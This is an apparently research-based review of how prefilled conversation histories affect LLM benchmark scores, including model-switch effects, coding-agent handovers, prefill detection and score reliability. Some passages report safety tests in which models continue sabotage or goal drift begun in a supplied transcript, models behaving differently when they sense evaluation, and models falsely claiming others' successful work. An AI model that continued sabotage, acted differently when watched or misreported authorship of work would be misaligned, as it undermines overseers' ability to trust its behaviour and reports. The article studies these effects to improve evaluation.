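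A history could also be easier to continue if a related model wrote it. On CoQA, switching between GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 changed scores by between −0.5 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was significant. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the models' shared conventions make the switch smoother. They may be right, but GPT-5.2's score changed by less than 1 point whichever of the eight models wrote the history, including those from other companies, so its score may not depend much on the history in this task. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained about 10 points when either of the other two wrote the history, so the effects between related models aren't always small.

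*Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports a clearer family effect. Gemma and Llama models continued partly written reasoning on maths problems better when a model from their own family had started it. This task is closer to a response prefill than to a conversation history, since the model has to continue from the middle of another model's argument.

### When the score includes the writer's work

A more basic problem with the Multi-IF results is that the score also counts constraints that the writer met or missed, because a conversation passes only if it satisfies all the constraints accumulated by the third turn. Khraishi and colleagues acknowledge that the switch effect therefore combines the quality of the writer's replies with the tested model's response to them.

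The choice of model for the earlier turns could produce a large switch effect even if the history had no influence on how the next model responds. Suppose model A satisfies the constraints of the first two turns in 60% of conversations and model B does so in 45%, and B handles the third turn correctly 75% of the time regardless of the history. B would pass 34% of conversations when it writes all three turns and 45% when A writes the first two, a switch effect of +11 points.

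GPT-5-nano's largest gain came with histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passed 33.3% of conversations with its own histories and 46.5% with Sonnet's, matching Sonnet's score on its own histories. Khraishi and colleagues think that stronger writers set a pattern of compliance that weaker models then follow. The scores fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Sonnet had simply met more of the early constraints. Grading only the last reply would separate the two explanations.

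The same problem affects tests in which the first model changes something outside the conversation. Matos, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Handoff Curves*, studied 47 function-calling tasks in which an automatic rule had switched from Qwen3 8B to a larger model partway through. The success rate was 32.1%, compared with 72.1% when the switch came before the first step. A task counted as solved only if the software ended up in the right state, and the smaller model may already have made changes that the larger one didn't undo.

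On CoQA, only the last answer is scored, and the tested model can always consult the text. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the tested model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers instead of checking them against the text. But F1 measures shared words, so a change of style can also affect the score. If the human answer is "Virginia" and the model answers "in Virginia", it scores 67 out of 100 even though the answer is correct. A tested model that copies the style of a wordy history would lose points this way.

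The questions in CoQA, like those in QuAC, follow on from human answers, so some writers' answers probably fit the next question better than others', and this too would appear as a switch effect. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) ran into this problem even with people when they collected extra answers to CoQA's questions. They showed each person the original answer after every guess, which raised the human score by 5.4 points in a pilot.

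### A fall from fourth to seventh

Changing which model wrote the history can change how the evaluated models rank. The table compares the nine models' CoQA scores on their own histories with their scores on histories written by GPT-5-nano.

| Tested model | Own history | Rank | GPT-5-nano's history | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | .786 | 1 | .765 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .784 | 2 | .776 | 1 |
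| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .778 | 3 | .758 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | **.774** | **4** | **.730** | **7** |
| GPT-5-mini | .757 | 5 | .751 | 4= |
| GPT-5.2 | .750 | 6 | .751 | 4= |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .724 | 7= | .726 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .724 | 7= | .737 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano | .689 | 9 | .689 | 9 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 would rank below both GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 if all three were given the same histories prepared with GPT-5-nano, but above both if each model generated its own.

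However, the evidence for the fall in rank is weak. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's score runs from .728 to .820 on its own histories and from .672 to .775 on GPT-5-nano's. Only .021 separates fourth place from seventh on GPT-5-nano's histories, so another 200 conversations could easily put these models in a different order.

The fall in DeepSeek's score is better established, because it comes from comparing the same conversations and is significant at the 99% level. But it is the largest loss among 72 effects, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. DeepSeek scored lower after histories written by each of the other eight models than after its own, by about 2 points on average, although chance high scores on its own histories could account for some of this.

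DeepSeek also ranks seventh on histories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best models on this test, so a weak writer isn't the only possible cause. It stays fourth on histories by Gemini 3 Flash. The top and bottom of the table are more stable than the middle. The same three models take the first three places, and GPT-5-nano comes last, whichever of the nine models wrote the history. Changing the writer therefore matters most for models with close scores, which are common on leaderboards.

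### Taking over from another coding agent

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found larger effects in coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They paired a weaker model with a stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model started the task, and the other took over at one of seven points in the first half of a typical run.

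The model that took over always inherited the edited files. In one condition it also received the full record of the earlier work, including the commands, their output and the first model's reasoning. In another it received only the files, the original task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the percentage of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model that the pair closed in brackets.

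| Handover | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Full record | Record dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% (47%) | 72.4% (64%) |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% (36%) | 79.7% (84%) |
| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% (50%) | 60.9% (28%) |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% (79%) | 75.4% (53%) |

(The scores for a model working alone vary between rows because each row includes only tasks that the starting model hadn't finished by the switch. The researchers calculated the bracketed figures at each switch point and then averaged them, so they differ slightly from what the other columns would give.)

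A stronger model that continued a weaker model's full record recovered less than half of the gap. Dropping the record improved the stronger model's performance by 3.1 points in the Claude pair (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 points in the GPT pair (9.2 to 15.4). When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, dropping the record lowered performance by about 5 points in both pairs.

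Dropping a record also shortens the context, which might help by itself. But when Ganz and colleagues replaced the record with a short summary, Sol recovered only 40% of the gap. It made no difference whether Luna or Sol wrote the summary. For this pair, Luna's conclusions therefore seem to have done more harm than the length of its record.

The experiment has no condition in which a model loses its own record halfway through a task. If Sol also did better after losing the record of its own first attempt, the benefit would come from a fresh start and have little to do with Luna. The experiment shows that a weaker model's record can hurt performance, but not that it does so because another model wrote it.

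A stronger model might be more critical of the record if it knew that another model had produced it. Models given the full record were normally not told this, so Ganz and colleagues added a message telling Opus just before it took over from Haiku. The share of problems solved rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, compared with 72.1% on the same tasks when the record was dropped. The message may have helped a little, but Opus still solved far fewer problems than the 78.8% it solved alone.

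### Models pick up habits from the history

A model can also adopt the working habits of the model that wrote its history, even if that model made no mistakes. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out series of connected shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, and switched models between tasks. In one shopping example, the small Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B had both bought the right products so far. When the small model continued from its own history, it searched with a few words and bought the wrong item. When it continued from the larger model's history, it wrote more detailed searches like the larger model's and bought the right one.

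The small model's habits also carried over to Qwen3.5-27B. While shopping, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the small model did. When it continued from a history the small model wrote, it did both about as rarely as the small model.

Choi and colleagues compared the change in a model's score with how much stronger or weaker the history's writer was than the tested model. The correlation was 0.93 across three pairs of models and three kinds of task. It was still 0.91 when they kept only runs in which both histories had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks, so differences in the number of earlier failures can't fully explain it. Histories with the same successes can still differ in usefulness, for example in how well they record what the agent found. Both correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers subtracted the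 tested model's own score from both quantities, and any error in that score moves them in the same direction.

As in the coding experiment, what helped depended on the direction of the switch. Replacing the small model's history with summaries raised the larger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, but doing the same to the larger model's history lowered the small model's score from 28.6 to 14.7.

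Habits in the history can also affect safety tests. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund while messages from stakeholders urged them to put the environment first. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while newer models hardly did. The researchers then had the newer models take over from one of GPT-4o-mini's runs. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

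The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to prioritize patients, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over under the same kind of pressure. In the investment test, a model that took over also had to sell the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought, a complication that a purely textual history lacks.

A prefilled investment test with GPT-4o-mini's history would therefore find plenty of drift in some models that hardly drift when they work alone.

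### What carries over from agents to dialogue

Unlike a chat history, an agent's record contains long command outputs, and the files it describes stay changed after the switch. The size of the effects in coding agents is therefore a poor guide to their size in dialogue. Ganz and colleagues also tested dialogue directly, using 535 sharded tasks.

In these conversations, the model that finished mattered more than the model that started. Averaged over early, middle and late switches, Opus recovered 86% of the gap when it took over from Haiku, and Haiku recovered 31% when it took over from Opus. Ganz and colleagues explain that no model can solve the task until the user has sent the last requirement. A coding agent, by contrast, is given the whole problem at the start, so the first model can settle on a bad solution before the switch.

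The late switches came just before the last reply, as in the switch matrix. Only that reply counted towards the score, so the problem with Multi-IF doesn't arise. Subtracting each model's score on its own history from its score after the switch gives these switch effects, in points:

| Task | Opus after Haiku | Haiku after Opus | Sol after Luna | Luna after Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −12.0 | +20.0 | −1.0 | +11.0 |
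| Database queries | −4.7 | +3.7 | +4.7 | −0.9 |
| Function calls | 0.0 | +3.9 | +3.9 | −2.8 |
| Maths | 0.0 | +3.9 | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| Describing data in words | −3.7 | +5.1 | −4.3 | +3.6 |
| Average | −4.1 | +7.3 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

In the Claude pair, as with the coding agents, the weaker model gains and the stronger one loses. The GPT pair doesn't show this pattern clearly. Each figure comes from one run of about 100 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

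The effects on code are large enough to take more seriously. Code was also the task on which models did worse when researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged", possibly because the models no longer had a draft to extend. Haiku's 20-point gain may likewise come mostly from having Opus's draft to extend.

A better history doesn't always help, though. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could build on correct reasoning steps by other models. Qwen3-1.7B gained no more from the steps of the far larger Qwen3-235B than from those of other models. Models also often rejected a correct answer they were given and went on to a wrong one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a history written by the strongest available model will raise every tested model's score, or raise all scores equally.

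## Can models tell that a history is not their own?

Some models can tell that a history is not their own when asked directly, but they do so unreliably and almost never mention it unprompted. This ability matters for measurement because a model that recognises a prefilled history may respond to the test rather than to the situation the test is meant to create.

At turn 8 of the walking-holiday conversation, the tested model might drop the route recommended in turn 3 because the earlier replies don't look like its own. If it would have kept to a route it had recommended itself, the prepared transcript makes it look less consistent than it is.

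The problem is more serious in safety tests where the supplied transcript shows an assistant that has already begun to misbehave, and the evaluator checks whether the tested model continues. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage in 7% of such tests and that Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7's result is less reassuring if the model could tell that it hadn't started the sabotage, because it might still continue sabotage it had started itself. The institute advises caution with these results, partly because models are getting better at noticing evaluations.

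### Detection, resistance and disavowal

The most detailed study of the question is *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). It defines *prefill awareness* as a model's ability to distinguish text it produced itself in the current conversation from assistant text that someone inserted or edited.

Three behaviours can indicate that a model recognises a history as not its own. *Detection* means the model says, when asked, that it didn't write the text. *Resistance* means its next reply moves away from the inserted text and back toward its usual answer, whether or not it comments on the text. *Spontaneous disavowal* means the model says, without being asked, that an earlier reply wasn't its own.

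Resistance is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, since a model may return to its usual answer only because it strongly tends to give that answer.

### A test with harmless questions

A model that refuses to continue a harmful reply may be reacting to the harm rather than to who wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 harmless either-or questions written by GPT-5, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept, for that model, only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. Eight models had enough stable preferences to be tested, but each had its own set of questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

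The researchers inserted text in three places. Two of the insertions were response prefills, which supplied either the beginning of the model's reasoning or roughly the first 25 words of its reply and stopped mid-sentence so that the model had to continue. The third was a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. This third insertion is the most relevant here because it is a prefilled history, though only one exchange long.

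The inserted text argued either for the option the model preferred or for the other one. After the model had replied, the researchers asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer at once, without reasoning. As a control, they asked the same question about conversations with no insertion. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its preference:

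| Inserted text | Detected | Detected, but the model went along with it | Not detected, but the model resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Beginning of the reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged text as foreign in the untampered conversations, so its flags elsewhere were almost certainly correct. However, it missed about two-thirds of the response prefills and 91% of the inserted earlier replies. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost nothing.

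These rates may understate how well a model would detect another writer's text, because in this part of the study the tested model had written the inserted text. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a given option and then placed the result in a conversation where it would normally have argued for the other, so the text differed from its usual answer in opinion but not in style.

The wording of the question also matters. Wang and colleagues measured its effect with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of inserted texts a model flags and the share of genuine texts it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. Opus 4.5 scored near 50% with the standard question when the inserted text was an earlier reply that argued against its preference. It reached about 70% when it could reason first, or when the question explained how insertion works and what signs to look for. A question that didn't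 mention tampering gave lower accuracy than the standard one.

Warning Opus 4.5 about possible insertions at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. In untampered conversations with a complete earlier reply, the warning also raised the rate at which the model falsely resisted its own work from 1% to 12%.

### Style and disagreement have different effects

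The correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08 across all models, places of insertion and directions of argument.

To find out why, the researchers had four other models rephrase the inserted texts without changing the arguments. Among the three Claude models, another model's style multiplied the odds of detection (the chance that the model flags the text divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.5, that would raise a detection rate of 9% to about 32%. An argument against the model's preference multiplied the odds by only about 1.7, and for Haiku 4.5 this effect could be due to chance.

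Resistance showed the opposite pattern. An argument against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 in all eight models, while rephrasing had little consistent effect.

The finding that style drives detection applies mainly to Claude. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the direction of the argument, not to the rephrasing, and the other four models detected too little to analyse. Those four might still notice a large enough difference in style. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of texts rewritten in capital letters with exclamation marks, but 96% of texts rewritten in cutesy internet slang. DeepSeek V3 flagged 7.5% of the slang texts.

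The effect of disagreement on resistance is partly built into the measure. A model counts as resisting when its final answer differs from the one the inserted text argues for. A model that ignored the inserted text and always gave its preferred answer would count as resisting every text that argued against that answer and none that argued for it, even if it couldn't tell who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate resistance due to recognition from resistance due to settled habits.

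Two of their other results suggest that settled habits explain much of the resistance. Opus 4.5 resisted more on questions where its preference had initially been more consistent, but it didn't detect the inserted text more often. The researchers also tried questions about ethics and the model's own values. With inserted reasoning, resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. When Opus 4.5 objected to the inserted text in these conversations, it usually blamed the question or called the text its own mistake.

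Detection and resistance may be more closely linked in individual conversations than the correlation of 0.08 suggests. The table implies that Opus 4.5 resisted in just over half of the conversations in which it detected an inserted earlier reply, and in just under a third of those in which it didn't. But the detection question came after the model's new answer, so a model that had contradicted the earlier reply could use that as a clue. Of 400 explanations that Opus 4.5 gave for detecting an inserted earlier reply, half cited a contradiction and 69% cited a voice unlike its own. Some detection may therefore result from resistance rather than cause it.

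### One replaced reply in a longer conversation

In their experiment most like a dialogue benchmark, Wang and colleagues used 198 conversations from two public datasets. In each test item, they marked one assistant turn and either left it unchanged or replaced it with text from another source, usually one of six other models. Fourteen models read the same conversations and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the marked turn was to have a different source from the other assistant turns.

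The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen original one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every replaced turn above every original scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.80, followed by three other Claude models between 0.71 and 0.76. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below 0.5, so they tended to give higher estimates to original turns than to replaced ones.

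An AUROC of 0.80 is well above chance, but it means Opus 4.6 would rate the original turn as more suspicious in one comparison out of five.

The result also doesn't show that the models recognise their own writing, because the original turns came from the datasets, not the tested model. The models only had to notice that one turn didn't match the rest. In one example, the surrounding assistant replies are short and casual, while the replacement is a formal answer with a long list. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that turn 85 out of 100, citing the shift in style, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 10. Models might do considerably worse on a benchmark history in which the same writer produced every assistant turn, because it contains no such mismatch.

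The best detectors were poor at identifying which sentences were foreign. Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This may reflect the scoring method more than the models' ability. When the researchers replaced a whole turn, the correct answer was every sentence in it, so a model that named only the most telling sentence got a low score.

The models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked about it. The researchers sent the same conversations as ordinary message histories, followed by a request to continue helping, and collected 38,808 replies. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so on their own initiative. In one conversation about a personal conflict, the researchers had inserted an irrelevant passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that passage 100 out of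 100 for tampering when asked, but ignored it when asked only to continue the conversation.

### Misleading clues

Wang and colleagues also tested models on transcripts they really had written. Six models worked on software problems, on other agent tasks and on everyday chats. The researchers then reloaded the finished transcripts and asked each model whether it had written the assistant's side. (For Claude models they left out transcripts by other Claude models, which might have been too similar.)

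| Model | Software problems | Everyday chats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 49.5% |

The figures are balanced accuracies for one wording of the question. When the question explained how insertion works, Opus 4.6's accuracy on the software problems rose from 54.3% to 86.3%. When the question didn't mention insertion, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the chats fell from 74.0% to 53.5%. A general ability to recognise one's own writing should depend less on the wording. The researchers conclude that the models relied on whatever clues a particular set of transcripts happened to contain, and they identified two clues that have little to do with writing.

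One clue was a by-product of the testing software, which could add a hidden tag with an encoded identifier to the end of each GPT-5.2 reply it reloaded. The tags were invisible in the software's transcript viewer, but the tested model received them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as its reason for saying it hadn't written a transcript. On the chats, leaving the tags in shifted its answers by 24 percentage points. On the software problems, the shift was 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, this could easily be chance. To rule out such clues, an evaluator has to inspect the raw request sent to the model.

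GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. If the bias toward claiming successful work also exists in dialogue, models would accept gold histories as their own more readily than histories with injected errors, and the two kinds of prefilled test would differ in more than the number of errors.

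### Why 88% disavowal is hard to interpret

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 500 synthetic transcripts of an agent engaged in serious misconduct. They cut each transcript off near the end, had the model continue it, and then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the transcripts.

That answer was always correct, because another model had written the transcripts. But the test had no comparison set of misconduct transcripts written by Opus 4.5 itself, because it is hard to get a model to misbehave that badly of its own accord. If Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of all misconduct, whoever committed it, it would still score 88% on this test, but its balanced accuracy across both kinds of transcript would be 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that this control is missing.

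*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested ten open models on harmful replies that a response prefill had drawn out of them. No model reliably recognised these replies as the result of a prefill, and on average the models said they had intended 27.3% of them. What ability they had came largely from reasoning about safety and refusal. A model that disowns a reply because it is harmful may be unable to recognise that someone else wrote a harmless one, and nearly all the histories in dialogue benchmarks are harmless.

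### Noticing without being able to report it

Asking a model whether it wrote something may miss reactions that it can't put into words. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such reactions in models' predictions by measuring *entropy*, which is lower when a model is more certain of the next token. Five chat models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. The effect was largest in models of about 70 billion parameters and absent in those of about 2 billion. It was also absent in a version of Llama-3.1-70B without chat training.

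Whether this counts as recognition is open to interpretation. A model's own text consists of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising each incoming token is. The model may be registering that the text is predictable without representing anything about who wrote it. The distinction may matter little for measurement, since either way the model is in a different state after text it didn't write than after its own. In another comparison, the researchers kept the model and the multi-turn format the same and replaced only the assistant turns with a smaller model's. The internal patterns that track entropy and surprise changed almost completely, but manipulating most of these patterns had little effect on the model's output.

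Llama-3.1-70B could also report some prefills when asked. For example, the researchers asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". When asked about this after the reply, the model correctly answered that the beginning wasn't its own. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the user's request with that of a request to describe haggis. In the five topics where the model had reliably detected the prefill, its probability of reporting one fell from 56–99% to below 1% in four topics and 16% in the fifth.

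The model therefore seems to compare the reply with the one it was going to generate. This comparison didn't depend on the internal signals of surprise and entropy, so a model could react to foreign text without reporting it, or report it through a mechanism unrelated to that reaction. G. and Lindsey conclude that behaviour after a prefill differs from natural behaviour, which complicates evaluations that use prefills. However, their evidence on explicit reports comes from short answers by one older model. The prefills also named a topic the model wouldn't have picked, whereas the replies in a prepared history usually answer the user's question sensibly and would be harder to detect this way.

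### How far the results reach

*Prefill awareness*, posted on an AI alignment forum in March 2026 by Africa, Souly and colleagues, broadly agrees with the later study by Wang and colleagues. It reported that the ability to detect prefilled text was inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rarely apparent in normal conversation. All four of its authors also worked on the later study, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

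The models in these experiments are also no longer the most capable, and testing newer ones is difficult partly because of limited access. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* notes that developers who use a chat interface can set the earlier messages but usually can't begin the model's reply. For their test with harmless questions, Wang and colleagues excluded every model that didn't accept response prefills, although they could still have inserted a complete earlier reply. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept response prefills, so they can only be tested with complete inserted replies. That version of the test is also the most relevant to long dialogues, and the one in which Opus 4.5 detected least.

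Developers' system cards for new models report related measures. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6 in susceptibility to prefills and a significant increase in how often the model states that it may be in an evaluation. Susceptibility is closer to a failure to resist prefills than to a failure to detect them. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a section on measuring evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

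Evaluation awareness and prefill awareness overlap but can occur separately. A model may suspect a test because the scenario is implausible, even though it wrote every reply itself. It may also notice a reply it didn't write and assume that the user switched models. A low rate of evaluation awareness therefore doesn't show that a prefilled history went unnoticed.

### Does it matter if the model says nothing?

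This may hardly affect ordinary benchmarks, which never ask the model who wrote the history. In their replies to the 198 conversations, models almost never mentioned tampering and usually just continued, which supports this view. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 adopted the formal style of an inserted turn, though it had identified that turn as foreign when asked. A model that behaves this way would probably treat the prepared replies much like its own when answering a question like the one about the last day's walk.

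But silence doesn't show that the history had no effect. In the test with harmless questions, when Opus 4.5 abandoned an inserted earlier reply, it didn't acknowledge the change in 53% of cases. The classification of the 38,808 replies also recorded only whether a model continued, asked for clarification, corrected something or refused, so it would have missed a small loss of quality or consistency.

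The counterargument is least convincing for tests of consistency, such as the e-reader item in MultiChallenge. Opus 4.5 abandoned about a third of the inserted replies that argued against its preference, but only about 1% of its own replies. It may have done so because the inserted replies stated opinions it didn't hold, not because it recognized that they weren't its own. Either way, an evaluator who used the inserted replies to measure how firmly Opus 4.5 stands by its earlier statements would get the wrong answer.

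For ordinary tasks, an evaluator can measure how a history written by another model affects scores without knowing whether the tested model recognised that the history was not its own. The models in the switch matrix could have noticed this, so the switch effects, typically a few points, already include any effect of recognition. Evaluators can rarely make the same comparison for the safety tests, because it requires a history in which the tested model misbehaved on its own. They seldom have one, which is why they supply the misconduct.

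## Which kind of history gives reproducible scores and fair comparisons?

Prefilled histories make a test easier to repeat and can make comparisons between models more precise, but they don't guarantee fair comparisons, because a stored transcript can favour the same model every time the test is run. A test is repeatable if another laboratory can run it again on the same input, precise if chance has little effect on the result, and fair if no model gains or loses from a choice unrelated to its ability.

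### Can another laboratory repeat the test?

A stored transcript gives every laboratory the same conversation before the scored turn, even if the model that wrote it is no longer available. The tested model's reply can still vary from run to run, and so can the grade if a model assigns it.

In a live test, the conversation varies with the tested model's sampling, and a difference in an early reply can affect every later turn. If a language model plays the user, a new version of that model can change the results, and its developer may withdraw it. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests from a simulated user. The original benchmark paper had used that model, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

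The same paper also measures how the choice of user simulator affects the success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Three runs with the same simulator typically differed by only a few points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A more tightly controlled simulator may reduce this variation. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 490 scenarios in which the user's requirements change or conflict mid-conversation. A language model reads each reply and writes the user's next message, but fixed rules decide what the user does, such as correcting the assistant or supplying a missing fact. When the researchers replaced the simulator's underlying model with two others on 100 scenarios, no tested model's pass rate changed by more than 4 points.

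A live benchmark also has more parts that its developers may later change. For the public release of TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues replaced some scenarios and used newer models for the simulator and grading. The model they label OAI-5.5 averaged 39.9% in the original evaluation and passed 52.7% of scenarios in the revised one. They warn against interpreting such changes as improvements in the models.

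Even a perfectly repeatable simulator may be unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the user on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Two laboratories could therefore agree on a live score that overstates how well the agent would serve real customers.

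### How precisely can a test compare two models?

Suppose two models each pass about 70% of 200 test items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, for each score. For the difference between the scores, it also depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' results on the same item:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 − ρ) / 200)

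| Correlation between the models' results | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 points | 9.0 points |
| 0.5 | 3.2 points | 6.4 points |
| 0.7 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |

A correlation helps because a hard item tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other on each item removes the shared part. Without correlation, the evaluator would need 400 items to reduce the standard error to 3.2 points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this item-by-item analysis for comparing two models. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on many benchmarks, the difference between two models has about the same variance as one model's score. For models of similar accuracy, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

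Evaluators can also pair the results of live tests if every model starts from the same tasks. Shared histories may raise the correlation between models' scores further because they also give the models the same earlier turns. In a live conversation, a model's own earlier advice can make the last question easier or harder for that model alone. No published study seems to have measured how much shared histories raise the correlation.

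Prefilling improves the precision of a single score less than the similarity between repeated runs may suggest. With a pass rate of 70% and one run on each of 200 independent items, the standard error is 3.2 points whether the histories are prefilled or generated live. In a live test, some of that error comes from the particular histories the model happened to produce, which vary between runs. In a prefilled test, the evaluator chooses one history per item and reuses it in every run. The score therefore changes less between runs, but another editor's transcripts might have given a different score.

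Averaging several runs of a test reduces what Wang calls *prediction noise*, the variation between a model's answers to the same question. It doesn't reduce *data noise*, which comes from the particular questions in the test. In comparisons of two models, prediction noise was usually larger. If it accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the example with a correlation of 0.5, averaging four runs would lower the standard error from 3.2 to 2.3 points. No number of runs could bring it below 1.9, because they don't add new questions.

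Wang calculates that two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. With both, 2 to 4 points is enough.

Repeated runs cost more in live tests because each run requires generating a whole conversation. Conversations in TurnFlow averaged 9.1 exchanges and took about 9 calls to the tested model and 17 to the simulator. But Chen and colleagues estimate that simulating all the conversations for their original comparison of twelve models costs about $300, excluding grading and the cost of running two small models locally. At that price, many evaluators could afford a few repetitions.

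Some prefilled tests take several items from the same conversation. MTRAG, for example, has about eight tasks per conversation. These tasks share a topic and much of their history, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If results within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error would be about 1.5 times the one calculated by treating the tasks as independent. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for related results can be more than three times the usual ones.

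### Does the same history treat every model equally?

A constant history may still suit one model better than another, even though Bai and colleagues chose it partly for fairness. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, fell from fourth to seventh after receiving GPT-5-nano's replies. If the prepared histories lower one model's score by 4 points more than its rival's, adding similar items increases precision but only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong difference.

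Chen and colleagues tested how much one model's success or failure transfers to another model that is given its conversation history. They picked scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own live conversation. They then gave the model that had failed either the user's messages or the complete history from the conversation of the model that had passed, and repeated the test with the roles reversed.

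| What the tested model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages from the other model's conversation | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The other model's complete history | 62.5% | 60.4% |

A model's verdict changed in 3.6% of cases when it received only the user's messages from its own earlier conversation, and never changed when it received the complete history.

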